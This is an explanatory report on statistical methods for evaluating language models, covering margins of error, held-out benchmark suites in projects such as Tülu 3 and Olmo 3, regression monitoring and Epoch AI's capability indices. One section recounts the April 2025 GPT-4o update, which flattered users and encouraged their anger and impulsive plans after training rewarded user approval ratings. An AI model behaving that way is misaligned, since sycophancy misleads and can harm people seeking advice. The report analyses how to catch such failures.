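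One paper estimates that the two tied leaders' score of 79.2% on SWE-bench Verified was 0.9 points too high. It also ranked models on half of the tasks in each of 14 benchmarks and scored them again on the other half. The top model's first-half score was off by 2.38 points on average, and the paper's correction reduced this to 0.73.

### Partial pooling

Some groups will always be small. Herlihy, Truong and colleagues (2024), in *A structured regression approach for evaluating model performance across intersectional subgroups*, describe a test set of 5,000 diabetes patients that included only six Hispanic women over 80. Partial pooling makes estimates for such groups steadier by pulling each group's score towards the average, and it pulls hardest where there are fewest items. In the simplest case,

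estimate = w × group's score + (1 − w) × average score

w = variance between groups / (variance between groups + squared standard error)

The variance between groups measures how much their true scores differ. An evaluator can estimate it by subtracting the variance due to sampling error from the variance of the observed scores.

Suppose the average is 80% and true scores vary between groups with a standard deviation of 6 points. Two groups both score 60%, one on 25 items and the other on 400. Using the average accuracy to calculate the standard errors gives 8 and 2 points:

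| Items | Group's score | Weight w | Pooled estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 60% | 36 / (36 + 64) = 0.36 | 73% |
| 400 | 60% | 36 / (36 + 4) = 0.90 | 62% |

If most groups are close to the average, 73% is a better guess than 60% for the small group. But if the model does fail there, pooling hides the failure. A developer who requires at least 70% would investigate a score of 60% and approve one of 73%. The reason for splitting the benchmark is to find failures confined to one use case, but partial pooling treats an unusually low score in one small group as probably due to chance.

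*Small Area Bayesian Dynamic Borrowing* (2026) shows both effects in simulations of school tests. When the groups were alike, a method that pooled heavily had an average error of 5.2 points, compared with 10.8 for a more selective method. When the groups differed, heavy pooling was still much better for groups of three students or fewer, but worse for groups of more than ten. For groups of more than 30, its average error was 6.4 points, compared with 5.2 for the selective method.

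Pulling each group's score towards the scores of similar groups, rather than the overall average, can reduce the danger. Kawano and colleagues do this with a hierarchy of task types, so the score for a small group of legal translations could be pulled mostly towards the scores for other translations. A developer should also publish the unpooled score and the number of items, and collect more items whenever the pooled and unpooled scores would lead to different decisions.

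### Benchmark accuracy and generalised accuracy

The margin of error also depends on whether the developer wants benchmark accuracy, which covers only the test's own items, or generalised accuracy, which covers similar questions too. If a model gets the same 80 of 100 items right every time it takes a test, its benchmark accuracy is exactly 80%, but its generalised accuracy is still uncertain by about 8 points either way. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026; NIST AI 800-3) gives separate methods for estimating the two.

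The simple standard error is valid for generalised accuracy but too large for benchmark accuracy. A developer who wants to know how a model will handle next month's tax questions needs generalised accuracy, which has the wider margin of error.

Keller and colleagues also use generalised linear mixed models, which are common in other fields but rare in AI testing. A simple version looks like this:

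log(probability right / probability wrong) = model's ability − item's difficulty

A mixed model treats the difficulties of test items as random draws from a bell curve and estimates them together with the AI models' abilities. NIST tested 22 AI models on three benchmarks: GPQA-Diamond (science questions), BIG-Bench Hard (reasoning tasks) and Global-MMLU Lite (questions in several languages). It reported that the mixed models gave scores similar to the simple averages, but with narrower margins of error for generalised accuracy. Those margins are only as reliable as the extra assumptions that mixed models need, such as the bell curve.

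The method also separates variation between questions, some of which are harder than others, from variation between a model's attempts at the same question. The tested models averaged about 83% on two BIG-Bench Hard tasks, one about simple tables and the other about whether arguments are logically valid. Compared with the logic task, results on the table task varied less between attempts at the same question but more between questions.

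Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) points out that a developer can target failures that always affect the same tasks, but not failures that affect different tasks on each run. The same distinction helps with planning a test. If results vary mostly between runs of the same question, asking each question several times will make the score more precise. If they vary mostly between questions, only adding more questions will help much.

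### Items that do not represent the use case

All these formulas assume that the items represent the use case, and adding more items doesn't correct a biased selection. Suppose a developer writes 10,000 translation items, all from French news articles, and the model scores 80%. The margin of error is less than one point. But if 40% of a company's translation requests are for contracts in Finnish, and the model gets half of those and 80% of the rest right, its real score for that company is 68%.

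Kawano and colleagues demonstrated the problem with PRISM, a collection of conversations in which users had rated every response. They deliberately sampled rejected responses at about twice the rate of the others, then analysed the sample as if it were random. As the sample grew, the 95% intervals narrowed but the error in average satisfaction didn't shrink, so the intervals contained the true value far less than 95% of the time.

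Conversations that reach human graders because of a complaint or an automatic flag are a biased sample in a similar way. A developer can avoid this bias by drawing items at random from the work itself, with a known chance of selection for each. Rare requests, such as Finnish contracts, can have ten times the chance of selection that common ones have, as long as each rare request then counts a tenth as much in the overall score.

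## How many benchmarks are tracked while a model changes?

Developers who follow many benchmarks usually divide them into a development suite and a held-out suite. They use the development suite to guide decisions about a model and reserve the held-out suite for a final check. A few open projects publish both sets of scores, so outsiders can see how well those decisions carried over to the held-out benchmarks.

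### The monitoring routine

The developer first freezes the suite, including its items, groups, marking rules and test settings. The current model's score on each group becomes the baseline. The developer also sets a tolerance for each group, which is how far its score may fall before someone has to investigate. The developer then runs the same tests on each new version. If a score falls by more than its tolerance, someone repeats the test and reads the answers, and the team decides whether to fix the problem, accept it or hold the version back.

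A tolerance has to allow for chance. Suppose the two versions of the assistant answer the same items, with a correlation of 0.5 between their results. If nothing has really changed, a score will fall by more than the amount in the third column only 2.5% of the time:

| Use case | Items | Largest fall to expect from chance | Actual change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | 500 | 3.5 | +10 |
| Summarising | 250 | 5.0 | +4 |
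| Tax questions | 150 | 6.4 | −2 |
| Translation | 100 | 7.8 | −30 |

With a tolerance of three points on tax, an unchanged model would set off an alarm about 18% of the time. A developer who needs to catch a three-point fall must first collect about 1,500 tax questions.

Comparing each version only with the one before it can miss a slow decline. If the tax score falls two points in each of six releases, no single drop exceeds a three-point tolerance, but the score ends up 12 points lower. The developer should therefore also compare each version with a fixed older one.

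A score can also change because the marking is inconsistent. In Kumaresan, Madhusudhanan and Kezendirane's *Agaram 2.5B* (2026), a report on a small Tamil model, a language-model judge marked the same 100 replies four times and passed 57, 46, 49 and 52 of them. A tolerance of five points would be too narrow for that judge unless the developer averaged several rounds of marking.

Test settings can matter even more. *Apertus 1.5* (Xu, Turki and colleagues, 2026) gives two HumanEval scores for the same finished eight-billion-parameter model, 68.8 in a table comparing it with other developers' models and 85.5 in a table that follows its training. Its MMLU scores in the two tables are 70.5 and 70.6, so the HumanEval gap probably comes from how the team ran that test. A developer comparing the two tables could easily mistake this gap for a regression.

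Even a careful routine inflates development scores, because the developer keeps whatever raises them. The same happens when AI models do the developing. In *OWE-Bench* (2026), 14 models worked on long engineering tasks, and their results received both a development score and a hidden score. The development score was 10 to 22 points higher for 13 models and 35 points higher for the other, Argon. Argon would rank fifth by development score but ranked eighth by hidden score.

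### Tülu 3: a second test for each skill

Tülu 3 is a family of chat models that the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) released in 2024. The institute made them by post-training Meta's Llama 3.1, which means giving a base model further training to turn it into an assistant. Lambert, Morrison and colleagues (2024), in *Tülu 3*, chose six skills and paired development tests with unseen ones for all but safety:

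| Skill | Development tests | Unseen tests |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | MMLU, PopQA, TruthfulQA | MMLU-Pro, GPQA |
| Reasoning | BigBench-Hard (BBH), DROP | AGIEval English |
| Maths | MATH, GSM8K | DeepMind Mathematics |
| Coding | HumanEval, HumanEval+ | BigCodeBench |
| Following instructions | IFEval, AlpacaEval 2 | IFEval-OOD, HREF |
| Safety | Average of six tests | None |

The researchers did not look at the unseen scores while developing the models. They also designed the unseen tests separately, with prompts closer to how people talk to an assistant. Once the models were finished, they ran the unseen tests on earlier versions too, to check whether their development decisions had been good ones.

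Training had three stages. The models first learned from example answers, then from pairs of better and worse answers, and finally by trial and reward on tasks that a program can check. These are the changes in points from the end of the first stage to the finished model, using one development test and one unseen test per skill:

| Skill | 8B, development | 8B, unseen | 70B, development | 70B, unseen |
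|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | +2.3 | +3.8 | +4.2 | +4.7 |
| Reasoning | −1.9 | +3.1 | −0.7 | +1.8 |
| Maths | +12.2 | +3.1 | +9.3 | +0.1 |
| Coding | −2.3 | −4.1 | −0.5 | +9.4 |
| Following instructions | +9.6 | +6.7 | +1.1 | +1.0 |
| Average | +3.9 | +2.5 | +2.6 | +3.4 |

On average, the later stages raised scores on the unseen tests about as much as on the development tests. The clear exception is maths, where the larger model gained 9.3 points on MATH but almost nothing on DeepMind Mathematics.

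Lambert and colleagues concluded that they had overfit to MATH to some extent, and they suspect the answer format was the cause. MATH often requires LaTeX, a notation for typesetting formulas. Their models learned to use it and did so on DeepMind Mathematics too, where it often interfered with their working and made the marking program miss their answers. Some of the missing gain may therefore be correct answers that the program failed to count. Marking a sample of answers by hand would show how much of the missing gain this explains.

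The coding results are less certain. Of the 148 tasks in BigCodeBench, the smaller model solved 17 before the later stages and 11 after, a drop that could be chance. The larger model went from 18 to 32. Only the larger model improved, although Lambert and colleagues write that the later stages improved coding on the unseen test.

They also tested their choice of training data by leaving parts of it out of the first stage. Without the maths data, the smaller model lost 8.0 points on MATH and 9.0 on DeepMind Mathematics, so what it learned from that data generalised. Without the synthetic data written around invented personas, its score fell from 72.8 to 53.6 on IFEval but rose slightly on IFEval-OOD, from 17.6 to 18.0.

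IFEval checks whether a model obeys 25 kinds of precise instruction. IFEval-OOD has the same structure but uses 52 new kinds, such as starting each word with the next letter of the alphabet. The persona data raised the score by 19 points on IFEval, which the developers tracked during development, but had no measurable effect on IFEval-OOD. Anyone who saw only the IFEval score would have counted the persona data among the project's most useful datasets.

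Other developers' models also did much worse on the new instructions. Llama 3.1 70B Instruct scored 88.0 on IFEval and 34.5 on IFEval-OOD. Lambert and colleagues take such gaps as a sign that models generally overfit to IFEval, but the new instructions may just be harder. The persona experiment is better evidence of overfitting, because the two tests stayed the same and only the training data changed.

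Safety had no unseen test, although it was one of the skills that got worse during training. The smaller model's average on the six safety tests fell from 93.1 after the first stage to 85.5 at the end. Its score on one of the six, which uses prompts designed to trick a model into ignoring its rules, fell from 88.3 to 62.0.

### Olmo 3: 43 tasks for small and large training runs

Ai2 also kept development and held-out tests apart when it trained the base models for Olmo 2 and Olmo 3, the second of which it released in November 2025. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes a suite of 43 tasks, more than four times as many as for Olmo 2. Ai2 used the suite to choose training data, mostly by training small models on different mixtures and comparing the results.

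To group the tasks, the researchers collected 23,000 scores from 70 models and treated two benchmarks as similar if they ranked the models in a similar order. A clustering program grouped the most similar benchmarks, and the researchers moved a few by hand so that each group had one format. This gave six groups: multiple-choice science, other multiple-choice questions, short written answers, maths, code, and filling gaps in code. The groups are skills rather than use cases, but they match the decisions the team had to make. Someone who adds code to the training data wants to know how that affects coding in general, and any single coding benchmark is a poor guide to that.

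Small models are a problem because they do no better than guessing on many tests. Two mixtures of data can then look equally bad even if one is better. For small runs, the researchers therefore measured the probability that the model gave to the correct answer:

bits per byte = −log₂(probability of the correct answer) / (length of the answer in bytes)

A lower value is better. Suppose an answer is ten bytes long and a model gives it a probability of 1 in 1,024, which is 10 bits, or 1 bit per byte. If a different mixture raises the probability to 1 in 32, the measure falls to 0.5. The model would still almost never write the correct answer, so its ordinary score would stay at zero, but the developer can see that the second mixture is better. For larger runs, the team used ordinary scores.

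Some tasks were too noisy to guide decisions. To find them, the researchers looked at the last 50 checkpoints (saved versions) of an older model's training and ten other models of similar scale. Neighbouring checkpoints should score nearly the same, so a benchmark that varies as much between them as it does between different models can't show which model is better.

The team used three remedies. They replaced samples of 1,000 items with the full benchmark where one was available. They dropped some benchmarks, such as BoolQ, whose yes-or-no questions led models to swing between favouring one answer and the other. And they kept CruxEval, which tests whether a model can predict what a program will do, but left it out of the average for code. Unlike dropping the test, this lets them still see if the skill collapses.

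The group scores were useful because they showed a decline in one area while the average rose. The team tried five rounds of data for the middle stage of training. Between the third and fifth rounds, the average rose from 50.7 to 53.1 and maths rose from 48.7 to 57.1, but the score for filling gaps in code fell from 31.9 to 29.4.

Something similar happened when the team trained the model to read longer documents. In an early trial, a mixture with 66% long documents lowered scores on shorter tasks by 2.5 points, and one with 34% lowered them by only 0.8, so the team chose 34%. In the finished 32-billion-parameter model, this stage lowered the maths score by 8.3 points and left the code score unchanged. An average loss of 0.8 points had seemed acceptable in return for handling longer documents, but a developer who needed the model for maths might not have accepted that trade.

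### What Olmo 3's held-out tests showed

Ettinger and colleagues held out four benchmarks and did not run them on Olmo 3 before its release. This table compares the larger Olmo 3 base model with its predecessor and two other base models:

| Test | Olmo 2 32B | Marin 32B | Llama 3.1 70B | Olmo 3 32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maths, development | 53.9 | 49.3 | 62.0 | 61.9 |
| DeepMind Mathematics, held out | 22.0 | 26.7 | 40.3 | 29.6 |
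| Code, development | 20.5 | 30.8 | 36.3 | 39.7 |
| LBPP (coding), held out | 8.2 | 17.3 | 11.8 | 21.8 |
| BBH (reasoning), held out | 64.6 | 70.1 | 80.8 | 77.6 |
| MMLU-Pro (knowledge), held out | 46.9 | 48.1 | 50.4 | 49.7 |

Olmo 3 beat Olmo 2 on all four held-out tests. In maths, its gain was almost the same on the held-out test (7.6 points) as on the development tests (8.0). But its maths lead over Marin fell from 12.6 points on the development tests to 2.9 on the held-out test. It matched Llama on the development maths tests but was 10.7 points behind on the held-out one.

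Those comparisons suggest overfitting, and the training data makes it plausible. The three development tests in maths are GSM8K, a variant of GSM8K, and MATH. To raise the MATH score, the team had generated 100 new problems from each of MATH's 7,500 practice problems.

But the held-out test has its own quirks. Gaperon 8B, a small open model, scored only 16.9 on the development maths tests but 34.1 on the held-out test, DeepMind Mathematics, where it did much better than the far larger Olmo 3. With one held-out test per skill, a developer can't tell whether a gap comes from overfitting or from that test's quirks, so two or three per skill would help.

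BBH was probably less hidden than the other three. It is in the benchmark suite for Olmo 3's chat models, and the team sometimes checked a data mixture by quickly training a chat model on top and running that suite.

The researchers tuned Olmo 3 on one long-document benchmark, RULER, and held out another, HELMET. On the longest inputs, Olmo 3 32B was one point behind Qwen 2.5 32B on RULER and 1.4 points ahead on HELMET. This comparison gives no sign of overfitting to RULER, though the two benchmarks overlap a little.

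### Apertus 1.5: both suites at every stage

Apertus 1.5, a family of open models that Swiss universities and a national computing centre released in 2026, takes the practice further. Xu and colleagues report 37 development benchmarks and six held-out ones after every stage of post-training, and they did not consult the held-out ones when choosing between checkpoints. These are the average scores:

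| After training on | 8B, development | 8B, held out | 70B, development | 70B, held out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Example answers | 47.3 | 48.2 | 52.2 | 53.2 |
| Reinforcement learning | 49.3 | 50.2 | 55.3 | 55.7 |
| Preferences | 54.8 | 52.6 | 61.2 | 56.4 |
| The project's charter | 55.0 | 51.7 | – | – |

Reinforcement learning raised the development and held-out averages by similar amounts, but training on preferences raised the larger model's development average by 5.9 points and its held-out average by only 0.7. The two suites cover different skills, which weakens this gap as evidence of overfitting. Preference training mostly improved chat, tool use and safety, while the six held-out benchmarks test only knowledge, reasoning, maths and languages. One of the six, GSM8K-Platinum, is a corrected version of GSM8K from the development suite, so it is hardly an independent check. Tülu 3 had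 fewer pairs, but they were easier to interpret.

Individual benchmark scores also show changes that the averages hide. In the last stage, the smaller model learned to follow a published charter of principles, and its development average rose by 0.2 points. Its scores for chat and for following the charter each rose by about ten points, but tool use fell by 4.7 points and MATH by 3.2.

A larger regression appears only when the models reason at length before answering. In that mode, the smaller model's HumanEval score fell from 51.4 after the first stage to 26.2 after the last, while the development average rose from 50.0 to 55.1. Without the extra reasoning, its HumanEval score barely changed (85.3 to 85.5). The model may have lost some ability to combine reasoning with code. But Xu and colleagues warn that test programs often cut off long answers or fail to find the final one, so someone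 would have to read the failed answers to find the cause.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, one of the models in ChatGPT. The new version was sycophantic. It flattered people and encouraged their doubts, anger and impulsive plans. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how this version got through the company's review.

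The review included fixed tests of the model's personality and of skills such as maths and coding. It also included safety tests, which mostly concerned malicious users and high-stakes subjects such as suicide. OpenAI's own experts also spent time talking to the model. Finally, a small number of users tried it in an A/B test, which compares how people respond to two versions.

The fixed tests generally looked good, and the users in the A/B test seemed to like the new version. Some experts said that it felt slightly off, but they were more worried about its tone and style and did not name sycophancy as the problem. OpenAI had researchers working on related subjects, such as emotional reliance, but no test in the release process measured sycophancy. The company had to choose between good scores and a few people's unease, and it released the update.

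By Sunday 27 April, it was clear that something was wrong. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions that night, and on Monday it began to restore the previous version, which took about 24 hours. It later described the decision to launch as "the wrong call".

The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial when tested alone. One of them rewarded the model based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of ChatGPT's answers. OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. The A/B test also counted these ratings, so it partly measured what training had rewarded. A model that had learned to win approval by agreeing with people would probably do well on it.

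Nathan Lambert, one of the lead researchers on Tülu 3, estimated in *Sycophancy and the art of the model* (2025) that OpenAI checks something like hundreds of signals before a release. Hundreds more would not have caught the sycophancy unless at least one of them measured it. A benchmark with no translation items has the same problem, except that in OpenAI's case the missing score was for a behaviour.

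Deeply personal advice was also missing as a use case. OpenAI says that people had begun to use ChatGPT for it much more than they had a year earlier, and that it had not been a primary focus. Flattery can do much more harm to someone deciding whether to leave a marriage than to someone who wants a spreadsheet formula.

Lambert argues that researchers naturally trust measurements over gut feelings, and that having so many scores makes it easy to believe they cover everything. But gut feelings are hard to act on. He points out that slightly odd models are common and that it can be very hard to work out what is wrong with them. A company that held back every update that bothered a tester might release very few.

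A better response is to test whether the unease is justified before deciding. The experts could have written prompts in which someone describes a bad plan or an unfair grievance, then compared how often the old and new versions simply agreed. About 40 prompts would usually be enough to detect a 20-point change, and the test would take much less work than withdrawing a model.

OpenAI said it would add sycophancy tests to its release process. It also promised to:

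- treat problems with hallucination, deception, reliability and personality as reasons to block a launch, even when the A/B test looks good;
- give more weight to what its expert testers say;
- consider an early trial for users who volunteer to give feedback;
- improve its fixed tests and A/B tests;
- announce even subtle updates and explain their known limitations.

The new sycophancy tests check for a failure that had already happened. Testers and volunteers matter more for catching the next failure, because they can notice a problem nobody has written a test for.

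### When a held-out suite wears out

A held-out suite becomes less reliable each time someone uses it to make a decision. Suppose a team trains ten versions of a model, tests them on the same 400 held-out items, and releases the one with the highest score. If each version's true accuracy is 80% and their results have a correlation of 0.5, the released version's score will overstate its accuracy by about 2.2 percentage points on average. The average excess is 0.8 points with two versions and 3.2 with 50.

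Publishing scores on held-out benchmarks can show developers of later models where an earlier one was weak. *Olmo Hybrid* (2026) used the Olmo 3 suite, and its developers again did not use the held-out benchmarks until release, but Olmo 3's scores on them were already public by then. Published test items can also end up in training data. Benchmarks also change roles. AGIEval and GPQA were unseen tests for Tülu 3, but a year later they were part of the main suite for Olmo 3's chat models.

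Recording each use of a test set makes its loss of independence visible. Kumaresan and colleagues published a chart of which test sets had influenced which decisions about their Tamil model. They had used one set of 100 chat prompts to help choose between checkpoints and had written training data to fix the failures it revealed, so they no longer treated it as an independent test. They were right to be careful, because three rounds of this targeted training improved some of the scores it aimed at, but on 50 everyday prompts that had played no part in it, the later model did better than the earlier one on seven and worse on six.

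For the final check, the team kept another 100 prompts sealed. The project's files held only their hashes, which can confirm a text but not reveal it. Before using the prompts, the team chose its model and set a rule: a judge had to prefer this model to each of two earlier ones by at least ten points, with a 95% interval above zero. The model beat one of them by 30 points but the other by only three, with an interval from −12.5 to 18.5, so it failed the rule. The team reported the failure and released the model anyway. It also labelled two later uses of the sealed prompts as exploratory, so readers know those results count for less.

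When a held-out test has worn out, the developer can move it to the development suite and put a new one in its place. To keep the history usable, an older model has to take the new test too:

| Model | Old test | New test |
|---|---|---|
| Version 5 | 84 | 71 |
| Version 6 | not run | 75 |

Version 6 scored four points higher than version 5 on the new test, but someone who saw only version 5's 84 on the old test and version 6's 75 on the new one would think the model had got worse. The developer can't add those four points to 84 and claim a score of 88 on the old test, because a point on one test isn't necessarily worth a point on the other. Running both versions on both tests once would show whether the two tests agree. Alternatively, the developer could replace a quarter of the items at each release and compare versions only on the items both were tested on.

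Xu and colleagues expanded their suite from 27 benchmarks to about 50 and ran the earlier Apertus base models on the same tests as the new ones. *OPEN-1B* (2026) compares its model with OLMo 2 1B on ten tasks. The OLMo 2 report left out five of them, so the OPEN-1B developers ran the older model themselves. It scored 26.9 on MMLU, the same as the published score, which is good evidence that their test settings matched the original ones.

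This works only while the older model is available. A company that builds on someone else's model should run any new test before the provider withdraws the old version. Models that act as judges can also become unavailable. Xu and colleagues had to leave one chat benchmark out of their release tables because its judge wasn't available for those runs. If a developer has saved an older model's answers, a new judge can mark them again, so that both versions have scores from the same judge.

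## Do scores in different fields rise and fall together?

Across many models, scores in different fields mostly rise and fall together. A language model that ranks high on maths benchmarks usually ranks high on coding benchmarks too, and one number per model predicts many of its scores fairly well. But individual models depart from this pattern, and at times whole fields have lagged far behind the others, so a developer who tracks only a handful of benchmarks may miss weaknesses in other use cases.

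### The case for one general ability

Epoch AI compared 15 benchmarks, with at least five models in common for every pair. For each pair, it calculated the rank correlation between the models' scores, which ranges from −1 if the benchmarks rank the models in opposite orders to 1 if they rank them in the same order. It grouped the benchmarks into maths, coding, reasoning and other. The median correlation was 0.79 for benchmarks in the same category and 0.68 for benchmarks in different ones. A model's rank on a coding benchmark is therefore almost as good a guide to its rank in maths as to its rank on another coding benchmark.

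Researchers use factor analysis to find hidden quantities that could explain why scores rise and fall together. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) applied it to 156 models and ten benchmarks, and found that one factor accounted for 75% of the variation in scores. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) reviews two earlier analyses. In one, Ilić and Gignac found a general factor that accounted for 65.6% of the variation. In the other, Burnell and colleagues found separate factors for comprehension, reasoning and language modelling, but comprehension correlated with the other two (0.51 and 0.43).

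In *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, Krakauer (2026) used principal component analysis to find the weighted sum of benchmark scores that captures the most variation between models. For 19 models and five benchmarks, this sum, called the first principal component, captured 90% of the variation. In tests of human intelligence, the figure is typically 40% to 60%.

These numbers probably exaggerate how alike the fields are, because they mix old and new models. Here are six invented models:

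| Model | Year | Maths | Coding |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2022 | 20 | 30 |
| B | 2022 | 25 | 25 |
| C | 2022 | 30 | 20 |
| D | 2026 | 80 | 90 |
| E | 2026 | 85 | 85 |
| F | 2026 | 90 | 80 |

Within each year, the better a model is at maths, the worse it is at coding, so both correlations are −1. But across all six models, the rank correlation is 0.54, and the ordinary correlation, which uses the scores themselves, is 0.96. Neither of these six-model figures would help someone choose between D, E and F.

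Epoch warns about this effect in its own data. One of its benchmarks covers models from GPT-2 XL (2019) to Claude Opus 4.5 (2025), and models that far apart will rank the same way on almost any test. Fiction.liveBench covers only models released since December 2024, so its rankings can differ more from those of other benchmarks.

Krakauer tried to remove the effect by analysing each period separately, using four benchmarks. The first component captured 92% of the variation among eight models from March 2023 to March 2024, 80% among seven models from the following six months, and 64% among four models from later on, after the arrival of models that reason at length before answering. This decline is weak evidence of growing specialisation because the groups are tiny. The scores of four models can vary in at most three independent ways, so the first component would capture at least a third of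 the variation even if the scores were random.

### How the Epoch Capabilities Index works

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) gives each model a single number based on Epoch AI's collection of 41 benchmarks. The method comes from item response theory, which examiners developed to compare students who had taken different exams. The predicted score of a model on a benchmark is

predicted score = 1 / (1 + e^(−slope × (capability − difficulty)))

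This logistic formula gives an S-shaped curve. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. The score approaches 100% as capability rises above the difficulty and 0% as it falls below. The slope sets how quickly this happens. Epoch AI gives the example of two benchmarks that both have a difficulty of 145.4:

| | WeirdML (slope 0.08) | ARC-AGI (slope 0.21) |
|---|---|---|
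| Predicted score at ECI 140 | 39% | 25% |
| Predicted score at ECI 150 | 59% | 72% |
| ECI points needed to go from 20% to 80% | about 35 | about 13 |

ARC-AGI separates models more sharply when their ability is close to its difficulty, but its scores bunch near 0% or 100% sooner, so it covers a narrower range of models.

A program estimates every capability, difficulty and slope together by fitting them to the observed scores. This makes it possible to compare models that have no benchmark in common, as long as other models' scores link their benchmarks. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) introduced the method with 1,324 scores from 179 models and 38 benchmarks, covering about a fifth of the possible model-benchmark pairs.

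The scale is arbitrary. Epoch AI sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, and measures everything else relative to them. It reports that the best available model has gained about 14 points a year since September 2024.

Ho and colleagues say that one number can't fully describe a model and that they chose it for simplicity. Predictions based on it were still fairly good, accounting for an average of 81% of the variation between models on benchmarks with more than 40 scores. But Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better than predicted on SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark, while Gemini 2.0 Flash did worse. On GeoBench, which uses images, Gemini models did better than predicted and several Claude models did worse.

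The index is also only as general as its list of benchmarks. Ho and colleagues think their list leans towards maths and reasoning, and point out that splitting one benchmark into two similar halves would roughly double its influence. Epoch AI adds that a highly specialised model may get a low ECI even if it is excellent in its own field, and that tuning a model to the benchmarks can inflate its score. Jiang, Kwon and colleagues (2026), in *Can We Trust Item Response Theory for AI Evaluation?*, caution that AI benchmark data often differ from the human test results that the standard statistical methods were designed for.

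### An index for each field

Epoch also publishes indices for single fields, such as maths and software engineering. Epoch AI's *Domain-specific ECI* explains the calculation:

1. **Fit the general index.** This gives every benchmark a difficulty and a slope.
2. **Freeze the benchmarks.** Their difficulties and slopes stay as they are.
3. **Refit the models.** Using only the scores from one field, the program finds the capability for each model that brings the predicted scores closest to the real ones.
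4. **Rescale.** Claude 3.5 Sonnet is again 130 and GPT-5 is again 150.

A model needs scores on at least two benchmarks in the field. To estimate the uncertainty, Epoch repeats the third step thousands of times with randomly resampled scores and slightly different benchmark values.

For example, take a model with a general index of 155 and two invented maths benchmarks, each with a slope of 0.1:

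| Maths benchmark | Difficulty | Predicted score at 155 | Model's real score | Predicted score at 160 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contest problems | 150 | 62% | 73% | 73% |
| Research problems | 160 | 38% | 50% | 50% |

The model beats its predicted score on both maths benchmarks. Its actual scores are what one would expect from a model with a general index of 160, so its maths index is 160 (leaving aside the final rescaling). Its weaker results on other benchmarks bring its general index down to 155.

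The index compares a model with other AI models, so a high index doesn't mean the model is good enough for the work. If every model were poor at translating contracts, one that was slightly less poor could have a translation index well above its general one, but a tenant or a law firm would still get bad translations from it.

The indices also can't show which field is improving faster, because the rescaling fixes Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150 in every field. If maths ability grew three times as much as coding ability between those two models, both indices would still rise by exactly 20 points. A developer can use the indices to see whether a family of models has moved from below its general index to above it in some field, but not to compare long-term progress between fields.

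In May, Epoch AI's *Claude overperforms at software engineering and underperforms at math* (2026) reported that the software index for Anthropic's Claude models had been above their general index in most generations. Their maths index had been below the general index, but for Opus 4.6 and 4.7 the difference was less than a point.

The general index includes almost no cybersecurity benchmarks, so Epoch added 34 and fitted a separate version for cybersecurity. A model's score on the general index reflects hardly any evidence about its security skills, even though cybersecurity is one of the uses of AI that governments worry about most.

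### "Claudiness" and why scores go together

Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* (2025) describes a principal component analysis of the index's data, done to find what the index's single number left out. The analysis covered only benchmarks from 2023 onwards and models with at least eight scores. The first component captured about half of the variation and gave every benchmark a positive weight, so it resembled general capability.

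The second component was much smaller, and only just larger than random data would produce. It gave these benchmarks the largest weights:

| Benchmark | What it tests | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| The Agent Company | Office work by agents | 0.42 |
| OSUniverse | Using a computer | 0.37 |
| VideoMME | Understanding videos | −0.35 |
| OSWorld | Using a computer | 0.35 |
| Factorio Learning Environment | Playing a factory-building game | 0.33 |
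| VPCT | Predicting physical events from images | −0.28 |
| FrontierMath Tier 4 | Very hard maths | −0.26 |

A model scores high on this component if it is better at working as an agent than its general ability suggests, and worse at images and advanced maths. The five highest-scoring models were all versions of Claude and the five lowest were all from OpenAI, so Epoch called the component "Claudiness".

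This analysis was missing many scores, so Epoch estimated each one from the five most similar models. These estimates may hide some real weaknesses, because a model that is unusually bad at something it was never tested on will get an ordinary score for it.

Epoch offers two explanations for the large first component. There may be one deep ability behind all the scores, so that improving it makes a model better at everything. Or the abilities may be separate, and developers may work on all of them at once because customers want models that can do many things. The benchmark scores would look much the same in both cases, but a use case that no developer has worked on would improve only if the first explanation is right.

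Claudiness is slight evidence for separate abilities, because Anthropic concentrated on coding agents and its models did not become exceptional at advanced maths as a by-product. Later results also fit this view but don't settle the question. According to The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath's toughest problems*, Claude Opus 4.5 scored below 10% on Tier 4 in early 2026, while the later Fable 5 reached 88%, ahead of GPT-5.5's 75%. The old weakness in maths has gone, perhaps because Anthropic worked on maths or because its models improved in general.

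Some evidence also supports wider generalisation. Epoch AI's *9 big questions benchmarks can help answer* (2026) reports that models have improved at puzzles from a game whose name Epoch keeps secret, although developers are unlikely to have trained them on it. On one of Epoch's benchmarks, models also program almost as well in rarely used languages as in common ones. Epoch still lists the cause of the correlations as an open question.

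### What more than one dimension reveals

Results for single questions let researchers test how much a general factor leaves unexplained. *AI Cartography* (Hardy, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) does this for more than 4,000 models on the six benchmarks of the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of open models. It compares several possible structures by how well each distinguished right answers from wrong ones in held-out data. On a measure where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, a single general factor reached 0.90, and adding a separate factor for each benchmark raised this to 0.95.

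But six unconnected factors also reached 0.95, so the test gives only a weak reason to prefer the combined structure. Many of the 4,000 models were variants of the same few originals, which makes the sample less varied than it looks. Hardy and colleagues also ran an analysis that accounted for model size and training, and concluded that progress on one benchmark can come with worse results on another.

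In 2026, researchers refitted Epoch's index with four abilities per model instead of one, and included human test-takers ranging from average people to committees of experts. Most people find ARC-AGI's abstract puzzles easy but do little better than guess on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. Many models show the opposite pattern, so no single number can rank people and models correctly on both.

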